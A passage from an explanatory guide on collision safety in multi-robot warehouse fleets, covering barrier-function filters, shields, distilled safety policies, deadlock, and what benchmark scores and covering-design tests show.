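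The second condition can fail even if every robot has the layer, because an equal share of the duty to avoid collisions can be too much for robots that are less able to dodge. In simulations with thirty robots of five types, robots that could only drive forwards had no permitted action in 13.5% of time steps when every pair split the duty equally. Kim and colleagues' method reduced this to 6.6% by giving more of the duty to the robot in each pair that can dodge more easily. When no action is permitted, the robot brakes as hard as it can.

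*Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) uses an auction to divide responsibility for avoiding a collision, based on how hard it would be for each robot to give way. Any such rule is a convention that both robots have to follow. If their makers use different rules, each robot might calculate that it owes 30% of the avoidance and the other owes 70%, so together they would do only 60% of what is needed.

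### Assuming cooperation or assuming the worst

A safety layer can avoid relying on neighbouring robots by preparing for anything they could do. Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition*, designed such a layer for a simulated team of two drones and a ground robot. For each neighbour, it marks out the area that the neighbour could reach within a tenth of a second at top speed. It then scales down the robot's proposed action, in steps from 100% to zero, until the predicted path stays clear of these areas. The layer needs the neighbours' positions, sizes and top speeds, but not their policies.

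However, the drones' filter can't make a drone brake or dodge unless the policy already outputs that action. A drone's action is a force, so scaling it to zero leaves the drone coasting, slowed only by drag. Calzolari and colleagues evaluated the trained team in 200 simulated environments, but they report how many targets it found and not how many collisions it had, so their results don't show how safe the filter is.

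The label "non-cooperative" doesn't always mean that a layer assumes the worst. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2021) includes a "non-cooperative" barrier that limits a robot's approach speed to

√( 2 × braking power × (distance − safe distance) )

This is the highest speed from which the robot can stop in time if the other object is stationary. The barrier is designed for obstacles and assumes they don't move. It therefore suits a shelf but not a newcomer driving towards the robot, and it repeats the mistake of testing each robot only against a stationary box.

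A safety layer that assumes the worst about neighbouring robots can bring a team to a halt. Kim and colleagues compared their cooperative layer with one that treats each neighbour as a worst-case moving obstacle. The robots had 50 simulated seconds to travel between random starting points and goals in a square 11 metres wide. The table gives averages over 50 trials for each team size. A breach means two robots came closer than the required distance, not necessarily that they touched.

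| Robots | Reached goal, cooperative | Breaches per trial, cooperative | Reached goal, worst-case | Breaches per trial, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.4% | 0.1 | 33.4% | 0.0 |
| 20 | 94.7% | 1.2 | 3.9% | 1.4 |
| 30 | 89.6% | 5.1 | 1.0% | 1.4 |

With twenty robots, hardly any reached their goals under the worst-case layer, and it still had slightly more breaches than the cooperative layer. With thirty, it had fewer breaches, but robots that make little progress also have fewer encounters. The two layers differ in other ways too, so the assumption about neighbours may not explain the whole gap. More importantly, every robot in a trial ran the same layer, so the cooperative layer was never tested among robots that didn't cooperate. A test for the warehouse would have to include some robots without the layer.

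The worst-case assumption is so restrictive in crowded spaces because a robot has to react to what its neighbours might do. Suppose any neighbour could turn towards the robot at 2 metres per second. With α = 1 per second, the robot then has to back away whenever h is less than 2 metres, even from a neighbour driving past in the next lane, and most warehouse aisles don't have that much space.

In *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), each robot adjusts the constant in its barrier condition according to how much it trusts each neighbour, so it lets cooperative robots come closer than uncooperative ones. Like other methods that learn about a teammate by watching it, this one may adapt too slowly when two robots meet head-on for the first time.

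An operator can often establish whether robots will cooperate without observing their behaviour. Each robot could broadcast its version of the layer, and its neighbours could assume cooperation only if that version matches their own. They would assume worst-case behaviour from every other robot, including any whose messages don't arrive. If the ten newcomers are the same model as the original twenty, installing the same layer on all thirty is simpler still.

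### Shields for teams

A shield has to solve the same problem with a list of permitted actions. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) starts from a central shield, which software computes as a game between the robots and their surroundings. The software begins with all situations in which no robot has broken a safety rule. It then repeatedly removes any situation in which no joint action is certain to keep the robots within the set, until there are none left to remove. The shield permits only joint actions that keep the robots within the remaining set. This also rules out situations in which a collision is several steps away but already unavoidable, such as when a robot is moving too fast to stop.

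A central shield approves combinations of actions, so it needs every robot's planned action. If the robots can't communicate, each needs its own list of allowed actions, and every combination of actions from the different lists must be safe. For example, two robots at a doorway one robot wide collide only if both enter at once. If each robot may enter only when entering is safe whatever the other does, neither robot may ever enter.

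Melcer and colleagues' method starts with one safe combination of actions, such as both robots waiting, and then tries to add actions one at a time. It can add "go" to the first robot's list, because the second can only wait. It must then reject "go" for the second robot, which effectively gives the first robot the right of way.

In a grid world with two robots and 25 possible joint actions, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 actions and the split shields 22.07. The robots lost little freedom because robots that are far apart don't constrain each other. The shielded robots never collided, and on most maps they scored about as well with split shields as with a central one. In another test, two particles with momentum had to swap places without colliding or drifting too far apart. In the hardest version, agents without a shield broke the rules about 116 times in 100 episodes, and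 shielded agents never did.

Computing a shield is hard for large teams because the number of situations tends to grow exponentially with the number of robots. The grid world's shield had 71,130 states before simplification, with only two robots. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) computes a separate shield for each agent from the start, which reduced the computing time from hours to seconds in its case studies. Each agent may rely only on guarantees from agents earlier in a fixed order.

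A shield also depends on an accurate model. Melcer and colleagues built several versions of their models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones. Those models covered two agents on a grid. A real floor with thirty robots, uneven loads and late messages leaves more room for such mistakes.

Sometimes no useful split exists unless the robots make each other promises. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of such promises a contract. At the doorway, robot 2 might promise always to wait, so robot 1's shield can let robot 1 go through. The promises may depend on each other in a circle, so software has to check the whole set at once. It checks that the promises together imply the safety rule and that, from the starting position onwards, each robot always has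 an action that keeps the team within the contract, whatever permitted actions the others choose. During training, the robots try out the contracts that pass and learn to choose those that earn the most reward.

One of the group's six test environments is a small warehouse with two robots. An empty robot sometimes stands in the square that a robot carrying a requested shelf needs next, and the safety rule requires the empty robot to move out of the way. Adalat and colleagues found that ordinary split shields can't enforce this rule, because no action of the empty robot is safe against every possible action of the other. Adding contracts made the rule enforceable, and the software approved 16 of the 1,369 sets of promises it considered. All six environments had only two or three controlled agents, so the tests don't show whether the method works for a fleet.

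The proof requires every robot to choose only actions that its own shield permits. A newcomer without a shield may not meet this requirement, and could go through the doorway at the same time as robot 1. Contracts, like cooperative barriers, allow more useful behaviour than worst-case shields because they rely on every robot following shared rules, and both fail when a robot that doesn't follow those rules joins.

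### Training with a filter and then removing it

A central layer that sees all the robots and corrects their actions together does not have to split the corrections among them, but a decentralised team cannot use one once deployed. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) use a central layer during training to try to teach the robots' policies to act safely without it. The layer took 16.9 milliseconds per step for twenty agents, a third of the time available, and needed every agent's position and proposed action. Each agent's own policy took 0.6 milliseconds and used only local observations.

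The group trained policies with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, while a barrier filter corrected every dangerous action. When they simply switched the filter off after training, 98% of test episodes had a collision.

If a policy's action would drive a robot straight at another, the filter might change it to a gentle swerve. The robots don't collide, so the training algorithm scores the original action as a good one. The filter also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the policy isn't trained to escape from them.

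Gadipudi and colleagues made two changes. Their training algorithm learns only from actions that the robots carried out after correction, so it never assigns a value to a dangerous proposal. They also generate artificial situations in which a robot is close to another robot, a wall or an obstacle and heading towards it. The filter calculates a safe action for each situation, and the policy learns to imitate that action. No robot has to be in danger for the policy to learn this way, and no collisions occurred during training.

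The group tested the policies in a simulated arena 10 metres square, mostly with agents that had to cross to the opposite side of a circle with obstacles in the middle. With local sensing and no filter, the policies had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. Only 1,200 of these are evidence about teamwork, because the other 600 had a single agent, and having no collisions in 1,200 episodes is still compatible with a collision every few hundred episodes. In the hardest settings, 93% to 95% of agents reached their goals. CBF-RL, an earlier method for removing the filter, had collisions in up to 44% of episodes under the same conditions.

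The policies trained with three agents also worked in larger teams. There were no collisions with up to eight agents. With random starts and goals, collisions occurred in fewer than 1% of episodes with up to sixteen agents and in 3.3% with twenty. In the circle test, collisions began to occur with more than twelve agents.

An operator can learn even more from the versions the group trained with different weights on imitating the filter. The table shows how these versions performed without the filter.

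| Weight on imitation | Goals reached, 3 agents | Episodes with a collision, 3 agents | Episodes with a collision, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.9% | 0% | 36.0% |
| 25 | 94.7% | 0% | 18.3% |
| 50 (default) | 93.4% | 0% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 93.3% | 0% | 1.3% |

All four versions had a perfect safety record in the team size they had trained with. Engineers who tested only that size would choose the first version because it reached the most goals, but that version was by far the most dangerous in a larger team.

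Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a link between how closely a policy imitates the filter and how safe it is. If the policy never exceeds the closing speed that the barrier condition permits by more than ν, h never falls below −ν/α. With their value of α = 3 per second, a policy that is never more than 0.3 metres per second too fast uses up at most 10 centimetres of the safe margin, however long it runs, so small errors don't add up to a collision.

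To turn this into a probability, the proof needs a *coverage assumption*: there must be a constant C such that, at every step, the deployed team is at most C times as likely to be in any given set of situations as the training sample was. If the team can reach situations that the sample left out entirely, no such C exists and the bound disappears. Where the assumption holds, the probability that two robots, or a robot and an obstacle, are in collision at a given step is at most

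C × (average of ν² over the training sample) / (α × margin)²

Thirty robots around the packing stations, or a new robot that keeps left, could easily create situations that were not sampled in training. The bound is also too loose to guarantee anything over hundreds of steps. A rough calculation from the group's measurements puts it at about 4% per step for one obstacle, in a setting where only 0.7% of whole episodes had a collision.

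The probability bound applies only to agents that can change velocity instantly. The tests with up to twenty agents used agents with limited acceleration, and for these Gadipudi and colleagues say they rely on measurement instead of the bound. A separate proof shows that two agents with only local observations never collide, provided each satisfies its own half of the barrier condition. All agents in the tests ran the same policy, so there is no evidence about safety when agents run different policies.

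The group also flew the policies on teams of three and five small drones, with a motion-capture system supplying the positions. In 17 of 18 flights, no drone touched anything. In the other flight, two drones touched in a narrow opening because the policy itself had steered them together. The method is a good way to make a policy less dependent on its safety layer, but it doesn't justify removing every layer. A robot with such a policy can still have a stop zone, which would work even in situations missing from the training sample.

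### When caution stops the team

A safety layer that prevents collisions can also stop robots from completing their task. In *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology*, Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave simulated wheeled robots a safety layer that uses laser readings. The layer predicts where a proposed action will take the robot and checks whether a safety disc around that position fits into the free space. If it doesn't, the layer looks for a similar action whose disc does fit.

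With the safety layer, no trials ended in a collision, compared with between 31% and 45% without it, depending on how close the robots had to get to their goals. Teams of five to eight robots had no collisions either, but as the team grew, more trials ran out of time before all the robots had arrived.

| Robots | All robots arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 6 | 84% | 16% |
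| 7 | 78% | 22% |
| 8 | 68% | 32% |

Robots that reached their goals stopped there and became obstacles for the rest. The safety layer kept later robots out of the crowded area, so they waited or wandered outside it until time ran out. The same thing could happen at a warehouse's packing stations during the December rush.

Xiao and colleagues recorded no collisions in tests with up to eight robots that all ran their safety layer. This is a good test result, but it doesn't prove their claim that the layer guarantees zero collisions. The layer compares the robot's future position with the current laser readings, so it treats other robots as if they were standing still. The simulated scanner covers only the half-circle in front of the robot. When a proposed action is unsafe, the layer considers the proposed speed or 80% of it, combined with different turns, and the published formula doesn't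 include a full stop.

Barrier functions can cause deadlock even without crowding. Suppose two robots meet exactly head-on, and each policy proposes driving straight ahead. Each layer reduces its robot's speed to αh/2, so h shrinks as e^(−αt). With α = 1 per second and an initial h of 0.5 metres, h is about 3 millimetres after five seconds, and the robots have practically stopped while still satisfying the barrier condition. The layers would permit a sideways movement, but each selects the permitted action closest to the proposal, which is to drive straight ahead more slowly, so neither robot gets past the other.

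The usual remedy for deadlock is to add a sideways push. The reference controller that Gadipudi and colleagues use to generate safe examples steers clockwise around anything in its path. By their formula, two robots that meet head-on both move to their own left. This works because both follow the same rule, and policies trained on the examples learn to keep left. A newcomer that keeps right would move to the same side as the robot it meets, so the remedy can bring back the original problem of clashing conventions.

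A shield can rule out deadlock directly if engineers list it as a forbidden situation. Adalat and colleagues did this for two trains on a single track. The shield then has to look far enough ahead to hold one train back before both enter the same stretch, which again requires a model of the track and the other train.

When a safety layer finds no safe action, it usually stops the robot, as Sun and colleagues' filter does. Stopping is not always safe, as the dropped beam and the taxis in San Francisco's junctions show, and a fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air.

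On the warehouse floor, the spacing and exit requirements can conflict. When the fire alarm rings, robots on the exit route need to leave within 30 seconds, but a safety layer that enforces large gaps may hold each of them in place because the others are too near. One solution is a separate alarm mode with a low speed limit. At 0.2 metres per second, the warehouse robot stops within about 8 centimetres, so the robots can leave the route close together without their braking strips overlapping. The layer must also use these shorter stopping distances, because it will keep the robots where they are if its gaps are still based on full speed.

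## Judging what a benchmark score shows

Companies that sell robot policies often cite benchmark scores to support them. A *benchmark* is a standard task with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare training methods. For cooperative policies, the score is usually the team's average reward in self-play. This average can help an engineer choose a training method, but it is weak evidence about accidents, and even weaker evidence after the team changes.

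### What the common benchmarks measure

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each policy controls one soldier in a small StarCraft II battle. The score is the share of battles the team wins against the game's built-in opponent, so a win with one survivor counts as much as a win without losses. Overcooked, the kitchen game behind OvercookedV2, gives points for delivered dishes. In the card game Hanabi, two to five players share one score. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, so the players depend on hints from each other.

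The Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE) is the benchmark closest to the thirty robots. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a grid on which robots fetch requested shelves. Each robot sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it, and the team earns reward only for completed deliveries.

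Collisions can't lower this score directly, because the simulator prevents them. Robots that constantly drive at each other only lose time. If two robots try to enter the same square, the simulator lets one through and holds the other back. According to the developers' guide, *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments*, a robot that is blocking others goes first, and otherwise the choice is arbitrary.

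In another version of the same task, InstaDeep's *RobotWarehouse Environment*, a collision ends the episode. The reward still counts only deliveries, so the team loses nearly all its potential reward if robots collide at the start, but none if they collide at the very end.

Reports often reduce results to one average. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Warehouse Automation* (Allman, Thang and colleagues, 2025), a student project, gives an average of 3.25 for two RWARE robots and 1.45 for six. The drop doesn't show what happens when a team grows, because the students trained a separate team for each floor and no team ever changed.

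### A higher average with worse accidents

Suppose engineers run two policies for 1,000 simulated hours each, with one fire alarm an hour. As before, each delivery adds 1 point to the score and each collision subtracts 100. The numbers are invented.

| In 1,000 hours | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 200,000 | 190,000 |
| Collisions below 0.2 metres per second | 0 | 40 |
| Collisions above 1 metre per second | 12 | 0 |
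| Alarms after which the exit stayed blocked | 9 | 0 |
| Average reward per hour | 198.8 | 186.0 |

Policy A has a higher average score, makes more deliveries and has fewer collisions. But it is also far more likely to injure someone, because all its collisions happen at high speed and its robots sometimes leave the exit blocked.

A heavier penalty makes the comparison more misleading. At 1,000 points per collision, policy A leads by 38 points an hour instead of 12.8, because the penalty is the same at any speed. Blocked exits don't affect the reward. The fast collisions are also so rare that, if they occur at random, a 50-hour test of policy A will more likely than not contain none.

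Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, measured how much behaviour can differ between teams with similar scores. In their simulation, agents choose jobs spread over a grid. If several choose the same job, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. The researchers compared up to nine training methods, two at a time, in nine settings. In 121 of 276 comparisons, the average rewards were within 1% of each other. In 31 of those 121, one team had at least twice as many conflicts over jobs as the other, and in 38, one team lost at least twice as many turns as the other.

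This simulation leaves out collisions, and a lost turn is not an accident, so the study shows that equal scores can come from different behaviour but not that they come with different risks. It also shows that the average reward may change little when behaviour improves. When the researchers penalised conflicts during training, the conflict rate fell by 4% to 22%, depending on the method, while the task reward changed by less than 0.4%.

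Counting conflicts alone would be no better, since a team can also avoid them by doing little, as the QMIX agents did. Cardei and colleagues compared two widely used training methods in an RWARE warehouse with four robots. IPPO trains each robot with its own critic, while MAPPO uses a critic that takes the whole state as input. The simulator cancelled moves about 14 times as often with IPPO, but the IPPO team made 2.7 deliveries per episode and the MAPPO team only 0.12.

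### Winning without observing anything

A team can also score well without the skill the benchmark is meant to test. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained StarCraft policies that received only the time step and their own soldier's ID number. With no information about friends or enemies, each policy could learn only a fixed routine. On some maps these policies won as often as normal ones, and the researchers could train a good one on all but four maps.

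This worked because every battle on a map began with the same soldiers in the same places. Little was left to chance, so a routine that won once would usually win again. A warehouse team that also relied on a fixed routine could score perfectly on one recorded day of orders and fail on the next.

SMACv2, the group's replacement benchmark, randomises soldier types and starting positions for each battle and gives each type more realistic sight and attack ranges. The policies that could not observe the battle failed on every SMACv2 map.

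This is a smaller improvement than it seems for someone worried about changed teams. Each soldier type is as likely to appear in testing as in training, each map has a fixed team size, and all the policies in a team trained together. So a policy has to cope with new mixtures of familiar soldiers, but never with a teammate from another training run.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined whether popular benchmarks require agents to remember what they can no longer see and coordinate using local information, the skills that make decentralised teamwork hard. They trained policies on 37 scenarios using IPPO and MAPPO, both with and without memory, ten times each.

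One of their six measures compares scores. If networks with memory reliably beat networks that react only to the current observation, the team benefits from memory. The other five measure how well one thing predicts another in the recorded behaviour:

- how well a robot's current observation predicts its action
- how much its history adds to that prediction
- how much one robot's history and observation help to predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate itself has observed (*private information*)
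- how closely two robots' actions at the same moment are linked, beyond what their current observations explain (*simultaneous coupling*)
- how much one robot's past helps to predict a teammate's next action, beyond the teammate's own past (*influence over time*)

Simultaneous coupling, for example, is

I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ) / H(Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ)

H is the uncertainty about robot j's action, given both robots' current observations. I is how much that uncertainty falls when robot i's action is also known.

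Suppose two robots at a narrow doorway take strict turns, whatever they observe. From the observations alone, robot j is as likely to go as to wait, so its action has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing robot i's action removes all of that uncertainty, so the coupling is 1, the maximum. But robot i's past doesn't help predict robot j's action, because robot j's own past already shows whose turn it is. The two coordinate perfectly without reacting to each other. If a robot from another training run replaces one of them and starts on the wrong turn, both will go at once.

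In a finite sample, these measures are rarely exactly zero. The group therefore shuffled each robot's actions within an episode, which destroys any real connection, and counted a property as present if the measure exceeded the average for shuffled data.

The table shows how many scenarios have each property. MPE consists of simple tasks with moving dots, SMAX is a simplified imitation of the StarCraft battles, and in MaBrax several agents control different joints of one simulated body.

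| Benchmark | Scenarios | Benefit from memory | Private information | Simultaneous coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 (43%) | 26 (70%) | 24 (65%) | 30 (81%) |

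Memory reliably improved the score in only 43% of the 37 scenarios. By the group's measure, the policies' actions depended on their history in all of them, so in most scenarios the teams used their history without reliably scoring higher.

Memory could still be useful in some of the other 21. Hanabi players, for example, clearly have reason to remember hints, and Tessera and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit there to IPPO and MAPPO failing to use memory well. Five of the 21 are original Overcooked kitchens, where the players already observe everything. Without those five, the share that benefits is exactly half.

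In their abstract, they also state that coordination frequently relies on brittle simultaneous coupling "rather than robust temporal influence". Their counts support only part of this. Coupling was common, but influence over time was more common, and 20 scenarios had both. Only four had coupling alone, three of them original Overcooked kitchens. In the main text, they write more cautiously that coupling "can be brittle", for example when it comes from a rigid convention. They never paired a policy with an unfamiliar partner, so they didn't measure how brittle the coupling was.

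The figures in the last three columns may also be too high. Unrelated actions would exceed the average for shuffled data about half the time by chance, and the group counted a property as present if any agent showed it under any training method.

### What the audit means for a changed team

A robot working with unfamiliar teammates may have to work out how they behave from what it has observed so far. In more than half of the audited scenarios, memory did not measurably improve the scores of standard methods, so a high score in those scenarios is not evidence that a robot can learn its teammates' behaviour in this way.

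The score isn't evidence that the robot will fail, either. A robot that gives way to whatever is in front of it needs no memory, and it may work better with unfamiliar partners than one that remembers a lot about its old partners. The audit covered two standard training methods with ordinary networks, so a stronger method might use memory where these didn't. The audit also didn't include RWARE.

The group did test one kind of change, by adding noise to the observations in two MPE tasks. Scores fell further in the task where actions depended more on observations. A policy that follows a fixed routine may therefore pass a test with noisy sensors because it makes little use of them, and for the same reason it could be dangerous next to a new teammate.

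### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar states

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that players from separate training runs work badly together in the original Overcooked mainly because they reach states they never encountered in training, rather than because their conventions clash, which is the more obvious explanation. A partner from another run moves or times its actions slightly differently, and the player fails in the unfamiliar states that result, even though the two strategies are compatible.

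To test this, they trained ten pairs in the usual way and ten more that began their practice episodes in states collected from games that paired players from different runs. Each player still trained only with its own partner. In two of the five kitchens, players worked about as well with strangers as with their partners under either kind of training. The table shows the average scores in the other three.

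| Kitchen | Usual training: self-play | Usual training: cross-play | Extra states: self-play | Extra states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The extra states closed 87% of the gap in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. Unfamiliar states are a large part of the problem, but Gessler and colleagues overstate their result when they write that they nearly closed the gap in every kitchen. The method is also hard to use when the robots come from different makers, because the extra states came from games between the same policies that later had to cooperate.

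OvercookedV2, the benchmark that Jing and colleagues later used to test adaptive players, adds kitchens in which one player may know the recipe and the other may not. Extra states were not enough to make players work well with unfamiliar partners in these kitchens. In one of them, players scored 156 with their own partners and −17 with others, because players lose points for wrong dishes. Players trained with Other-Play did better with unfamiliar partners than players trained the usual way in all six new layouts, but they still scored far lower than with their own partners.

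The operator of the mixed fleet needs to know which cause is responsible, because the remedies differ. Engineers can use the simulator to recreate the situations where an original robot and a newcomer got stuck, once with two original robots and once with two newcomers. If either pair also gets stuck, the situation is at least part of the problem, and training from more varied starting points may help. If both pairs get out easily, a clash of conventions is more likely, and the makers will have to agree on a rule.

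### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still worth using, mainly because they make large experiments practical. The audit alone involved well over a thousand training runs, which would hardly be possible with physical robots. Benchmarks are also getting faster and more realistic. *JaxRobotarium* (2025) presents a simulator that runs up to 20 times as fast as an earlier platform and lets users test on physical robots in a public laboratory for free. *COMRAD* (Nguyen, Zhekov and Tomilin) gives each agent a first-person 3D view and generates new maps for every scenario.

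A failure on a benchmark is usually more informative than a success. If robots block each other on a simple grid with perfect sensors, there is little reason to expect them to do better on a real floor. Schäfer (*Task Generalisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained robots in small RWARE warehouses and moved them to a larger one with a different layout. The robots got stuck, and none delivered more than a few shelves.

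The same experiments pointed to part of the cause. Robots trained in one warehouse with their absolute coordinates as input couldn't cope even with longer or shorter blocks of shelves, while those that received only a picture of the nearby squares did much better. An engineer can learn this in a simulator before any robots are bought.

Engineers can also use benchmarks to search for failures instead of averaging over them. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents a method that selects test situations in which the agents' estimates of the achievable reward diverge sharply. The method exposed more failures than random testing or a search with genetic algorithms in most of the configurations tested across four benchmarks.

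### What a reported score must state

A score can count as safety evidence only if the report that contains it also states the following:

- The simulator and its version, including what happens when two robots collide. An RWARE score means little without this.
- The full scoring rule, and a separate count for each safety requirement. For the warehouse, these are overlapping braking strips and blocked exits, along with the speed of every collision.
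- How much work the team did in the same runs.
- The team configuration in training and in the test, including which training run each policy came from. If this is missing, assume that the robots were tested only with their training partners.
- Whether the policy in the test is the one that will go into service, and not just another product of the same training method.
- Whether a safety layer was running. The simulator in *JaxRobotarium* includes barrier functions, so a collision count from it describes the policy and the layer together.
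- The number and length of the test runs, with the worst results as well as the average.
- The scores of some deliberately poor alternatives, such as a robot that acts at random, a newcomer parked out of the way and a policy that ignores its observations. If one of these does nearly as well, the test doesn't measure cooperation.
- Everything that stayed the same throughout, such as the floor, the orders, the starting positions and the number of robots. The score is no evidence about what happens when any of these changes.

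## Choosing which teams to test and how many runs to make

A benchmark result applies only to the team that was tested, so an operator who expects the team to change must also test other teams. For the warehouse robots, testing every likely team thoroughly would take about 151 million simulated runs. Most operators will do fewer runs, and they should know what their tests leave out.

### Listing the teams the fleet may meet

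Testers start by listing everything about the team that may change in service. The settings below are invented, but a real list would look similar.

| What changes | Possible settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | 10 to 30 robots | 21 |
| Software | all original, all newcomer, both, or both with some robots one version behind | 4 |
| Radio links | all working, a fifth of messages lost, or steel racking in the way | 3 |
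| Loads | shelves only, or shelves and shared beams | 2 |

Any setting can occur with any other, so there are 21 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 504 team configurations. This count treats "both" as one setting, although a team of thirty can have 29 different ratios of original robots to newcomers.

Both safety requirements must also hold with any one robot out of action. Adding "one robot broken" to the list would double it to 1,008. It is simpler to switch off a random robot at a random moment in half of the runs, but then only those runs provide evidence about breakdowns.

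The operator can also shorten the list by banning some teams. A rule that every robot must run the current version before it may drive removes 126 configurations, a quarter of the list, provided the rule is enforced.

### Holding some teams out of training

To test the policies on unfamiliar teams, the engineers have to set some teams aside before training starts. If they pick 50 of the 504 at random, nearly every one will closely resemble a team used in training. For example, a team of 17 differs little from the teams of 16 and 18 that the robots trained in.

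Holding out whole blocks is more informative. The engineers could train with at most 25 robots and keep all 120 configurations with 26 to 30 robots for testing. They could also hold out one software mix completely. The test then goes beyond the training conditions, as the operator will in December.

A team is no longer held out once somebody uses its results to improve the policy. If a team of 28 robots blocks the exit and the engineers adjust the reward until it doesn't, that team has in effect become part of the training set. The engineers should therefore set aside a second group of teams and test them only when the policy is final.

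Retraining on all 504 configurations after a good result may well produce a better policy, but the result was measured on the old one. The engineers could not use the listed teams to test how the new policy handles unfamiliar teams, because it would have trained on all of them.

### Choosing the teammates for a test

If the operator already owns the robots that will join the team, the test should include their actual policies. For robots the operator hasn't bought yet, testers need stand-ins, and the easiest to get are policies from other runs of the same training method.

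Tests with partners trained by the same method are weak evidence, because the policies have usually learned from the same simulator and reward and from similar starting positions, and can share blind spots. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) compared partners from the same method with partners from different ones in the five original Overcooked kitchens. Most earlier methods scored substantially lower with partners from a different method, though the paper's own method held up well. Wolski and colleagues found that policies worked equally well with partners from differently written programs, but this is consistent with the paper's results because all those programs used the same method, Other-Play.

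A better set of partners includes several sources:

- Policies from other training runs and, if possible, other training methods.
- Hand-written policies, one for each known convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026) builds test partners like this, covering a task's known conventions evenly and without reference to any training population. For the warehouse, two passing sides and two priority rules would make four such policies.
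- Older versions of the robots' own software, which the fleet will meet whenever an update reaches only some of the robots.
- Faulty robots, such as one that has stopped, one that drives at half speed and one whose radio is silent.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) is an early example of such a mixture. It paired game-playing agents with a model that imitated people, with skilled agents that varied in network design and training time, and with untrained agents that had random weights. Each agent played ten episodes with each partner, which can be enough to compare average scores but gives almost no information about rare accidents.

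As in training, adding more partners doesn't help if they all behave the same way. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) therefore selects partners by how much the best responses to them differ. By that standard, one robot that keeps right and one that keeps left make a better test set than fifty that keep right.

### Covering every pair of settings

With the partners chosen, the tester still has 504 configurations to get through. A *pairwise covering design* is a shorter list of tests in which every setting meets every setting of every other kind at least once. Each of the 21 team sizes has to meet each of the four software mixes, so the list needs at least 84 tests. In this case 84 are also enough, because the radio states and loads can rotate through them. Here are the last twelve:

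| Robots | All original | All newcomer | Both | Both, one version behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | working links, shelves | lost messages, beams | racking, shelves | working links, beams |
| 29 | lost messages, beams | racking, shelves | working links, beams | lost messages, shelves |
| 30 | racking, shelves | working links, beams | lost messages, shelves | racking, beams |

Suppose the exit gets blocked only when there are thirty robots, both kinds of software with every robot up to date, and racking in the way. The design misses this failure because it tests thirty robots with that software mix only when messages are lost. The 84 tests cover a third of the 252 combinations of size, software and radio state. If the same failure occurs with 28 robots or more, the first row of the design includes it. Failures that occur across a range of sizes are therefore easier to catch than failures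 at one exact size. Covering every combination of three settings takes 252 tests, half of the full list.

The evidence for covering designs comes from conventional software. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, reports that in one NASA application a single setting triggered 67% of failures, combinations of at most two settings triggered 93%, and combinations of at most three triggered 98%. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, nobody has yet found a failure that needed a combination of more than six settings. But Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of faults or more, and call it insufficient for mission-critical software.

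It is unclear how well these figures apply to learned policies. A typical fault in ordinary code appears only when two or three "if" conditions are met, whereas a neural network combines all its inputs at once. *TestifAI* (2026), on testing deep learning systems, says the method assumes that most failures involve few factors. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) recommends covering designs to supplement other tests, such as random ones. It uses them for settings with a few distinct values and searches for failures among continuous settings, such as speeds.

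Unlike most software, robots can also pass a test once and fail it the next time. If a configuration blocks the exit in one run out of 100, a single run will miss the problem 99% of the time. Catching it with 95% probability takes about 300 runs, so the 84 tests require about 25,000 runs.

### Searching for failures

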